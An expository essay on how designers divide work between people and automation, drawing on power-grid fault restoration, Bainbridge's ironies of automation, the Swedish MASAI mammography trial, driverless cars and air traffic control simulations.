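# Human Involvement and the Use of Automation: Trade-offs in System Design

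## What the trade-off is

Most automated systems still depend on people. Designers of a power grid, a cockpit or diagnostic software have to decide which tasks to automate, which to leave to people, and whose decision counts when the person and the machine differ. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long argued over two difficulties in that choice. Giving people a central role can prevent a system from making full use of its automation. Adding better automation to a system that already works also tends to reduce what people do and are responsible for.

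The control room of an electricity company shows both. When a tree brings down a power line, everyone on that line (a "feeder") can lose power, including customers whose own stretch of wire is intact. Many companies now run software for fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes the sequence. Line sensors find the fault, and the software opens a switch on each side of it, then closes a switch to a neighbouring feeder to restore power to the undamaged stretches. The software can do this alone, typically in less than a minute, or it can wait for an operator to validate the plan, which can bring the total to five minutes or more. The power industry starts to count an interruption as a sustained outage at five minutes. Faster software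 would not remove the delay, because it comes from the operator's validation.

NSTAR, the company that served Boston, ran its restoration in three modes. In Mode 1, its older practice, operators planned and controlled the switching themselves. In Mode 2, a computer simulation produced the switching sequence, and an operator had to validate it before any switch moved. Mode 3 removed the validation step. NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops in Mode 2 and moved them to Mode 3 in 2013, so within a few years its operators went from planning restorations to checking the computer's plans, and then to monitoring the automated system. CenterPoint Energy in Houston still required validation when the Department wrote, but planned to drop it after gaining more experience with the equipment. Other companies are at an earlier stage. In 2023, the Michigan utility DTE began introducing the technology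 on all 3,300 of its feeders. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), a conference abstract, DTE's software had reached the stage of locating faults automatically but only advised on how to isolate them.

### Two separate claims

The trade-off involves two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a system with its current machines may achieve less when people have a central role than when they are further from the decision. The most obvious loss is time. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that human bias can undo an algorithm's consistency. The second claim is that, as engineers improve the automation over time, people do less of the work and can reasonably be held accountable for less of the outcome.

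Either claim can hold without the other. If a regulator permanently requires an operator to sign every switching plan, the operators' formal role stays the same size however much the software improves, while the delay becomes a greater disadvantage compared with what the software could do alone. In a chemical process so slow that the operator has an hour to consider each adjustment, approval doesn't reduce output, but a better controller can still take over the adjustments one by one until the operator has hardly anything left to do. To test the claim about a single moment, an assessor has to compare the system with and without its human step, while testing the claim about change requires a record of what people did before and after each upgrade.

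Both claims can be false in a given case. Where operators catch the software's mistakes, requiring their approval may improve the result more than the delay harms it. Automation also expands some jobs. The U.S. Department of Energy reported that restoration software required more training and expertise among technicians, engineers and grid operators, particularly in databases and data analysis.

### The terms

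Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. Researchers traditionally treated it as all or nothing, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Only later did they consider intermediate arrangements as a way to keep operators involved.

The stage of automation is the part of a task that the machine handles: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, which depends on how many stages it covers and how independently it works in each. NSTAR's Mode 2 and Mode 3 cover nearly the same stages, but the machine is more independent in Mode 3, so the degree is higher. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, and a well-known four-stage design procedure is based on doing so.

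The final say is the authority to make the decision that takes effect. The operator has it in Mode 2, although a computer wrote the plan, and the machine has it in Mode 3.

Writers on automation also describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, often loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test. A person is in the loop, and acts as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process finishes by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call this a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become routine.

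A person who neither approves nor intervenes in practice is out of the loop. This includes an operator who formally approves every plan without reading it, because the approval adds nothing to the decision. A person can also be in several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to do anything. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole "has a human in the loop".

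The best-known scale of automation is older than most of this vocabulary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels. SKYbrary, a reference site on aviation safety, gives a plain version for air traffic control:

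- At level 1 the computer offers no assistance.
- At level 4 it recommends one way to do the task.
- At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
- At level 6 it allows the human a limited time for a veto, and then acts.
- At level 7 it acts and always informs the human afterwards.
- At level 8 it acts and informs the human only on request.

At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. NSTAR's Mode 2 is clearly level 5, and Mode 3 is level 7 or above.

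Baum and Laux point out that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, though the scale makes it look like another small increment, because the system no longer needs the operator's approval to act. If the operator has fallen asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) raises a more basic objection, that the ten levels have only one dimension. He proposes measuring human control and automation separately and seeking high values of both. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* makes the same objection, using the example of drivers who decide for themselves whether to use a car's automated parking. The objection is fair, because if a scale defines more automation as less human control, the trade-off is true by definition and no experiment could count against it.

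The parking example is easy, though, because the driver has plenty of time to choose. A grid operator cannot weigh up a plan that the software completes in under a minute. The company can still decide beforehand which feeders will run automatically and under what limits. This gives it real control and is compatible with full automation, but the control is only over the rules, and nobody has a say in the particular case.

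### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote the classic account of what automation does to the people who operate a system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting the person who must do them.

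What remains is mostly of two sorts: watching the automatic system, and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again when they have to take over. That situation calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

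It also requires two kinds of knowledge, according to Bainbridge. The first is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and the less they use it, the harder it is to recall. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Early automated plants managed because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have that experience. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must act within seconds doesn't have time to do this and has to decide on very little information.

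Monitoring an automated process is more difficult than it looks, because people cannot pay effective attention for much longer than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A harder problem is that the operator has to check the computer's work, even though the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to assess the results if it was not good enough to run the process.

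Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, which could offset savings on staff. Later researchers took up parts of this argument under the names "deskilling" and "the lumberjack effect".

Restoration software has the same structure on a smaller scale. Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2012) describes a commercial product that, in automatic mode, carries out a restoration plan if the plan would not overload any part of the network. Otherwise, it holds the plan for an operator to review. The operator therefore deals only with the difficult restorations, without the practice that the easy ones would have given.

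How much this matters depends on what happens if the person fails. Bainbridge accepts that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, which removes much of the difficulty. The argument is strongest where the system cannot stop, as with an aircraft in the air. Power restoration is a milder case, since a botched handover usually means that customers wait longer.

In the same paper, Bainbridge also argues for the claim about a design at one moment, this time starting from what monitoring requires. If operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she reasons, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even where better methods exist. A designer therefore has to either give up some performance to make meaningful checking possible or accept limited checking to keep the performance.

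Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, calls the long-run problem the "automation conundrum" in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. As more automation is added to a system and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to have situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing now and what it will do next, and less likely to be able to take over. The conundrum is about what people are able to do, not how much work or responsibility they have, but Bainbridge argues that people lose the ability when they lose the work.

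Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps with little direction. The user becomes an approver who answers one permission request after another and eventually stops reading them closely, so the human oversight built into the design is lost in practice. The paper is a position paper, and they describe some of their evidence as early. They add to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation that a person who learns a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill needed to check the agent.

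### What designers want from people

Why keep people in the system, then? Efficiency is only part of the answer. Bainbridge already thought that some operations would never repay the cost of automating them, and that the public would refuse a dangerous system with nobody in it. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a regulator might have for requiring a human in the loop:

- to correct errors, fit a decision to its circumstances or offset bias
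- to act as a backup when the machine fails, or to stop it in an emergency
- to give reasons, so that the decision has legitimacy
- to protect the dignity of the people it affects
- to have someone to hold liable or to censure
- to stand in for other people and their values, or to show that someone has acted
- to slow the machine down
- to preserve jobs
- to connect the system with its users

They observe that policymakers rarely say which of these they want, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the human is helping.

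The four purposes of human involvement that matter most for design are accuracy, recovery from failure, accountability and legitimacy, and each makes different demands. A person included for accuracy has to remove more errors than they introduce. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide effective oversight into three increasingly demanding forms: taking over when the machine reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and what they call synergy, where person and machine together can outperform either alone. A person can be good enough at one of these and very poor at another. Recovery needs someone who has kept in practice, so Bainbridge's argument applies to it most directly.

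A person can be accountable only if they have enough knowledge and power to change the outcome. Otherwise, Gaube and colleagues warn, there is an illusion of control, and people are held responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Human involvement may provide legitimacy without improving performance, since someone who loses a benefit or a court case may care that a person made the decision, even if a machine would have made the same one sooner. And if the purpose is to slow the machine down, the five minutes the operator takes are an intended part of the design.

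The same approval step can therefore be worth keeping in one company but not in another. A utility that uses it to catch bad switching plans should reconsider it if operators never catch any. If the purpose is instead to keep operators familiar with the network, the utility has a reason to continue even if they never catch a bad plan, as long as they read the plans.

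## Dividing the work between people and machines

The best-known way to allocate functions is to list what people and machines are each good at. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the original list, which appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report on air traffic control in the United States. Its contributors thought that people did better than the machines of the day at:

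- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part at the right moment
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines did better at:

- responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
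- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many different things at once

A designer who follows Fitts's list breaks the work into tasks and gives each one to whichever side does it better, human or machine. Researchers call this the compensatory principle, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). In the textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe two alternatives. The first is to automate everything a machine can do, which is simple and popular but leaves people with the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described. The second is to choose the division that costs least, which appeals to whoever is paying but requires an accurate cost model that is hard to build. Fitts's approach at least takes human abilities into account.

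Lists like this go out of date. The 1951 contributors were careful to compare people with "present-day machines", and software can now recognize patterns in medical images at a level comparable to specialists. Updating the list would fix that, but the assumption that work can be divided into separate tasks is harder to fix. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, a blog post about running large websites, argues that engineers move constantly between judging, calculating, filtering and improvising, so passing the work between person and machine at every change would add too much overhead. The machine also tends to set the pace, and the person has to keep up.

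Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the whole method. They argue that automating one piece of a job transforms how people do the rest and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. In European breast screening, for example, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. If software replaces one of them, the other still looks at the same images for the same signs, but no longer has a colleague to catch a mistake and may see the software's opinion before forming their own. An allocation table would show that one task moved from a person to a machine, but not that the remaining radiologist's task changed.

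Dekker and Woods want designers to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" This is a better question, but designers still need a method for deciding whether a person, a machine or both should read the images.

### Choosing stage by stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a procedure that starts from much the same premise, that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. It has four steps:

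1. Choose which stages of the task to automate: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting.
2. Choose a level of automation for each of those stages. The levels can differ.
3. Find out what this does to the people involved, in particular to their mental workload, situation awareness, skills, and tendency to trust the machine too much. If the effect is bad, go back and change the stages or levels.
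4. Check how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and go back again if necessary.

The order in which a designer considers the criteria matters, because starting with reliability and cost could easily lead to automating each part that pays for itself. In a passage that Kitchen Soap quotes, Parasuraman and colleagues warn that optimising subsystems one by one does not usually optimise the whole system.

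Analysing also needs to be carefully distinguished from deciding. According to Hornbæk and colleagues, a machine that analyses only has to draw an inference, while one that decides must also contain assumptions about costs and values, even if nobody has written them down. Their example is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. It can recommend a manoeuvre that the pilot may ignore (level 4 on the ten-level scale), or it can take control if the pilot fails to act, which puts it between levels 5 and 8.

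Breast screening shows how the procedure works in practice. After each examination, the clinic decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested one way of dividing the work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The trial fits the procedure's stages well, though its designers did not present it as an application of the procedure.

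| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows a risk score beside each examination in the worklist | Take the images |
| Analysing | Scores each examination from 1 to 10, and marks suspicious areas if the score is 8 or more | Read the images without the marks, then with them |
| Deciding how many radiologists will read | Assigns one reader for scores up to 9 and two for a score of 10 | Set the rule beforehand |
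| Deciding on recall | Flags the riskiest 1% or so as "extra-high risk" | Make every recall decision, under an instruction to recall flagged cases unless they are obvious false alarms |
| Acting | Nothing | Recall the woman and investigate |

The software determines how many radiologists read each examination, but a radiologist makes the final decision about what happens to the woman. This falls short of selective automation, in which the software would clear low-risk examinations without a human reader, because at least one radiologist reads every image.

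The third step of the procedure is to consider how the division affects the radiologist. Marks on an image could distract from the rest of it, so MASAI's readers had instructions to turn them on only at the end of a reading. The designers deliberately made the overall risk score visible from the start. They wanted readers to be slower to suspect cancer in examinations where it was rare, which should reduce false alarms, and quicker where it was common, which should reduce misses. They called this a "beneficial bias". It could also do harm if a low score led readers to skim an image that the software had got wrong, and only a trial could show which effect was larger.

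The fourth step depends on how serious errors are, and the designer can adjust how many examinations get a second reader. If a share *p* of examinations gets one, each examination takes 1 + *p* readings on average, not counting meetings about difficult cases. The software's makers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. Using a second reader only for examinations that score 10 should therefore take about 1.1 readings per examination, 45% fewer than double reading. Using one for scores 8, 9 and 10 would take about 1.3, or 35% fewer. The choice depends on how many cancers the extra readers would find and how much a missed cancer matters compared with an hour of a radiologist's time. Whoever sets the threshold has to make that comparison, because the software cannot.

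Two economic models show how much can depend on this step. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* simulates 100,000 women invited to screening at age 50, and finds that replacing both readers with AI is very likely the most cost-effective option. Keeping both readers and adding AI brings the largest health gain per woman, but at too high a price. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* finds that AI alone misses the fewest cancers, 85 compared with 144 under conventional double reading. But it produces many more false alarms and raises total costs, and AI assisting a radiologist has the best economic profile. Both models' results depend on the accuracy figures and prices put into them, so designers in the UK and Singapore could follow the same procedure faithfully and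 choose different systems.

The procedure is also hard to apply in practice, because its third step requires evidence about how people will behave with a system that doesn't exist yet. The procedure sets out what designers should check and in what order, but not how to weigh, say, a lighter workload against poorer situation awareness.

### What happened in the MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, read the images. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

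The software gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of examinations, a little under the planned tenth. Hernström and colleagues report these results:

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and detection of the least aggressive pre-invasive kind did not rise. This lessens the concern that many of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone.

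Detecting more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report a final rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", and the top of the interval falls just inside that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better, because a difference this small could easily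 arise by chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, so the benefit for most of those women was earlier treatment.

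MASAI also gives some evidence about letting radiologists have the final say. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose examinations the software had flagged as extra-high risk. Had they followed every flag, they would have recalled about 400 women in addition to the 1,110 they did recall. Hernström and colleagues take this as proof that it is important to leave the decision to radiologists. It certainly shows that the radiologists did not automatically follow the software. But no group in the trial had its recalls decided by software alone, so the results don't show how a system with no radiologist, and perhaps a different threshold, would have performed.

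In a different Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm found that AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, were each on a par with two radiologists, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in 2023. They also tested AI as an additional reader alongside the usual two. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in that test did not know the AI's results, any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, and the three readers together did better than two.

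Hernström and colleagues note that earlier studies pairing AI with a single reader found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that MASAI did better partly because its radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies used different software and different populations. If it is right, how radiologists and AI exchange information matters at least as much as how many readings each does, which is close to what Dekker and Woods argued. MASAI used one brand of software in a country with unusually low recall rates, and because it tested the triage and the marks together, it cannot separate their effects.

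### Holding automation back

Some researchers think designers should avoid partial automation altogether. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, call their version the "cliff-edge" principle. Engineers usually automate a task bit by bit as the technology improves. Young and Stanton would instead keep the person in full control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand it over all at once.

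Their reasoning builds on Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they do not use. They add that automation that works almost all the time is the worst kind, because people come to rely on it and are unprepared when it stops. The engineer and psychologist Don Norman concluded in 1990 that such half-capable automation should be improved or removed.

The principle is narrower than its name suggests, because Young and Stanton don't object to automating small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or a faster response than any human could manage, such as a car's stability control. They also propose using the technology to inform drivers in the meantime. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, and part of the case for it was that over a quarter of road collisions were rear-end ones. But if drivers hit the car ahead because they misjudge its relative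 speed, the same sensors could show them the speed and the gap, or warn them, and leave the driving to them. In the four-stage procedure, this is a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information and none in deciding or acting. Young and Stanton accept that drivers with better information may take more risks.

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, developed a system that drove on freeways while a human driver watched, and let employees try it. Cameras in the cars filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed, according to what John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017. The company dropped driver assistance and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

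Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and now operates in several cities. In 2023, Young and Stanton thought it would probably be several decades before a car could drive with no human to fall back on, so this technology has advanced much faster than they expected.

Waymo skipped the stage at which a person and a machine share the driving, but it still introduced full automation gradually. It carried passengers on city streets for years before it began offering them driverless freeway rides in 2025. The company still has to decide which types of road its system can handle well enough. Where the system falls short, Waymo can withdraw the service without asking a passenger to take the wheel.

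Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which supports the decision to build a driverless car. The analyses are weaker evidence for the cliff-edge principle, because they compare the cars with human drivers in general, not with drivers who had good assistance. Young and Stanton acknowledge that the principle also has a drawback. They cite a model in which automated cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, and each year spent waiting for perfect reliability loses some of that benefit. Human drivers are not perfectly reliable either, so a more sensible test would be whether the machine alone does better than the best arrangement that includes a person.

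MASAI counts against their broader claim that anything between human and machine control "only causes problems for system performance", because it was an in-between arrangement and did well. The kind of task probably explains the difference. A mammogram doesn't change while the radiologist looks at it, and the radiologist reads the whole image, so there is no sudden handover and no long idle stretch. The cliff-edge argument is strongest where a machine controls something continuously and a person may have only seconds to take over.

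### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman argues that designers can often provide both automation and human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user points it, sees a preview, decides when to take the picture and can delete it. He also gives the example of a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. The patient decides when to press the button, clinicians set the limits, and the machine enforces them. The patient, clinicians and machine could all have more influence than with a plain drip, so it would be odd to say that the automation had reduced human control.

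Shneiderman has long held a version of this view. Hornbæk and colleagues recount a 1997 debate between him and the computer scientist Pattie Maes. Maes wanted software agents that learned a user's habits, watched for things the user might miss, and acted without prompting. Shneiderman preferred tools that users operate directly, because people can then predict what will happen, feel in charge and keep their skills. They eventually agreed that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly, but this did not settle how much the agents should do unasked.

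The right amount of human involvement changes from moment to moment, so a designer taking the joint-activity approach makes it easy for people to do more or less as the situation requires, instead of fixing who does what. Hornbæk and colleagues illustrate this with a horse. A rider on a familiar path can hold the reins loosely and let the horse choose its footing. If the horse goes the wrong way, the rider tightens the reins and directs each movement. Horse and rider can signal to each other the whole time, so the change is gradual. By contrast, in many partly automated cars either the driver or the machine is in control, with little in between.

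In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) turn the approach into fourteen rules for designers, which they drew from 120 articles and revised after two rounds of comments from practitioners. One rule that directly concerns the division of work, "Defer to people", means that users must be able to take full control and that the machine's output should not overwhelm their judgement. They cite the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

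The other rule is that people should be able to increase or decrease their involvement as quickly as the work demands. They need the time and the ability to step in, so the task has to remain one they could do without relying fully on the automation. In MASAI, software failures left 342 examinations without AI analysis, and two radiologists read them in the usual way. That was easy for a few hundred examinations, but a screening programme that had reduced its staff by the full 44% could not do it for everyone if the software failed for a month. To be able to, the programme would have to pay for radiologists it doesn't normally need, and so give up part of the saving that justified the software.

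Jalaeian and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the rules empirically. The idea of teamwork behind the rules is also disputed. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) reports that critics, including Shneiderman, fear that treating AI as a teammate will weaken human control. Xu would allow the partnership as long as people keep ultimate authority. That leaves open what that authority means when the machine acts faster than people can follow.

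### Where the conflict remains

In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) separate who does a piece of work from who has authority over it, and they assign authority action by action. For example, someone may have the authority to stop an experiment but not to start one. They suggest delegating routine and reversible actions broadly, and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to undo. They add that approval risks becoming a formality unless the person giving it can inspect the evidence, can ask for further checks and has real power to overrule the recommendation.

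On this basis, a person can control a machine through goals and limits alone if they can state beforehand what they want, a single bad action does little damage, and they see the results soon enough to change the rules. The camera meets all three conditions. Power restoration on an ordinary feeder mostly meets them too, since the company can write down the limits and a mistake usually means a longer outage.

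The software's choice of one or two readers in MASAI is a less clear case. The rule is simple, and a woman wrongly assigned one reader still has her images read once. But the last woman entered the trial in December 2022, and the figures for interval cancers came out in January 2026. A programme manager who set the threshold too high could correct it, but might not discover the mistake for years. In the meantime, a programme would be wise to have radiologists double-read a random sample of low-scoring examinations.

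The recall decision is different again, because radiologists contribute by judging individual cases. Nobody could have written a rule beforehand that picked out the 400 or so flagged examinations that the readers set aside, or they could have built it into the software. As long as radiologists can tell false alarms from cancers in ways that the software cannot, having them control only the threshold would reduce accuracy, and the programme has to pay for a person to look at each image. If the software becomes as accurate as the radiologists, keeping a human reader will need some other justification, such as patients' wish to have a person decide.

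The conflict is sharpest when an action is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose software detects that an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. If the software waits for the pilot's approval, it may act too late, and allowing five seconds for a veto delays the maneuver by five seconds. If the software acts at once and the pilot cannot override it, a faulty sensor can cause it to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Designers can reduce the problem by having the software act only at the last possible moment, when a competent pilot would already have turned away, so that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is in control. Some risk remains because either the pilot or the software must have the final say in those seconds, and whichever the designers choose will sometimes be wrong.

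Shneiderman's examples therefore show that more automation does not always mean less human control. But his argument is mostly a rebuttal to the claim about performance at a single moment. It is much weaker against the claim that people's role is shrinking, because the person who controls the rules is often not the person who used to do the work. In Swedish screening, whoever sets the threshold gained a new and powerful form of control, while the radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings.

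## Measuring what it costs or gains to give a person the final say

Whether the pilot or the software should have the final say near a mountain depends largely on how often each would be wrong. In lower-stakes systems, designers can often measure these error rates. A person with the final say can worsen a system's performance by reacting slowly, having time for only a limited number of cases, or overruling the machine when it is right. Any gain in accuracy comes from cases in which the person correctly overrules the machine.

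### Capacity

Unlike slow reactions, which matter when a situation changes quickly, limited capacity matters even if no single case is urgent. Suppose a machine produces 40 cases an hour and a reviewer needs four minutes to check each one. A reviewer who never takes a break can check 15 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 25 an hour and reaches 200 after an eight-hour day.

Making the machine faster doesn't help, because the reviewer still approves only 15 cases an hour even if it produces 80. To keep up with the original 40, the company could employ three reviewers, since 40 cases at four minutes each take 160 minutes, or about 2.7 hours of review. It could tell the reviewer to spend only a minute and a half on each case, but they might stop really checking, a familiar problem with approval prompts in coding tools. Or it could send the reviewer only some of the cases, but then it needs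 a good way to choose them.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic control has trouble with both speed and capacity. Controllers in the United States actively control every aircraft in their sector, a block of airspace, and normally have to keep any two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. This workload is the main limit on traffic in high-altitude airspace, according to Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*. Each sector therefore has a maximum number of aircraft, which was 18 in the sectors they studied. When traffic would exceed that limit, traffic managers often hold aircraft on the ground at their departure airports.

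Talking alone takes up much of a controller's time. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, counts about 14 radio transmissions for each arriving aircraft, not including the time for readbacks. One standard clearance takes 4.7 seconds to say. If every transmission took that long, the 700 needed for 50 arrivals an hour would fill 55 minutes. Saving one second on each would free more than 11 minutes.

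*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes a NASA experiment in which software detected when two aircraft were on course to come too close and warned participants, whose only task was to resolve these conflicts. In the manual runs, participants worked out each new route themselves with a planning tool. In the interactive runs, they could ask an algorithm for a solution, change it, and send it to the aircraft. Homola also ran the algorithm with no person resolving conflicts. The table gives the average number of times per run that two aircraft came closer than the minimum separation.

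| Traffic | Person, manual | Person with algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At triple traffic, people working manually let aircraft get too close almost once a minute. Most of these incidents disappeared when the algorithm proposed solutions and people decided whether to use them. So safety suffered mainly because people had to devise each solution themselves, and giving them the final say did not obviously reduce it.

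The experiment was small, however. According to Homola et al. (2008), a paper on the same study, the participants were four recently retired controllers and five students who knew about aviation. One of the retired controllers gave up during both manual runs at triple traffic. Homola ran the algorithm alone only once per scenario, so the small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The participants also had none of the other duties that real controllers have.

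A larger simulation in 2010 gave the software more independence. Prevot and colleagues had active and retired controllers run eight sectors for three hours on each of four days. The software resolved conflicts by sending new routes directly to the aircraft if the changes stayed within preset limits on delay, path and altitude, and referred the other conflicts to the controllers. If two aircraft were less than three minutes from getting too close, it sent a turn instruction without a controller's approval, because the flight crew would not have had time to receive, review and load a new route.

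Several sectors handled between 40 and 50 aircraft for long periods, and one briefly had more than 60, over three times the normal maximum. The workload controllers reported no longer depended on the number of aircraft. It rose with bad weather and tight arrival schedules, which they still dealt with themselves. The limit on traffic now came from the tasks left to people instead of the one that had been automated.

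Safety was less impressive. The researchers scripted 1,450 conflicts that would have brought aircraft too close if nobody had acted, and aircraft came too close 42 times in 12 hours, far too often for real operations. The software detected the conflict late or not at all in 64% of these cases, and controllers' mistakes contributed to 12%. In another 12%, the controller and the software issued clashing solutions, which can happen only when both are resolving conflicts.

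In 33 of the 42 events, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which is harder for the software to predict than level flight. The task controllers most often said they wanted back was approving climbs and descents, which would give them the final say in the situations the software handled worst. The simulation didn't test whether controllers would have done better, but these situations are a sensible place to look for a gain from human judgement.

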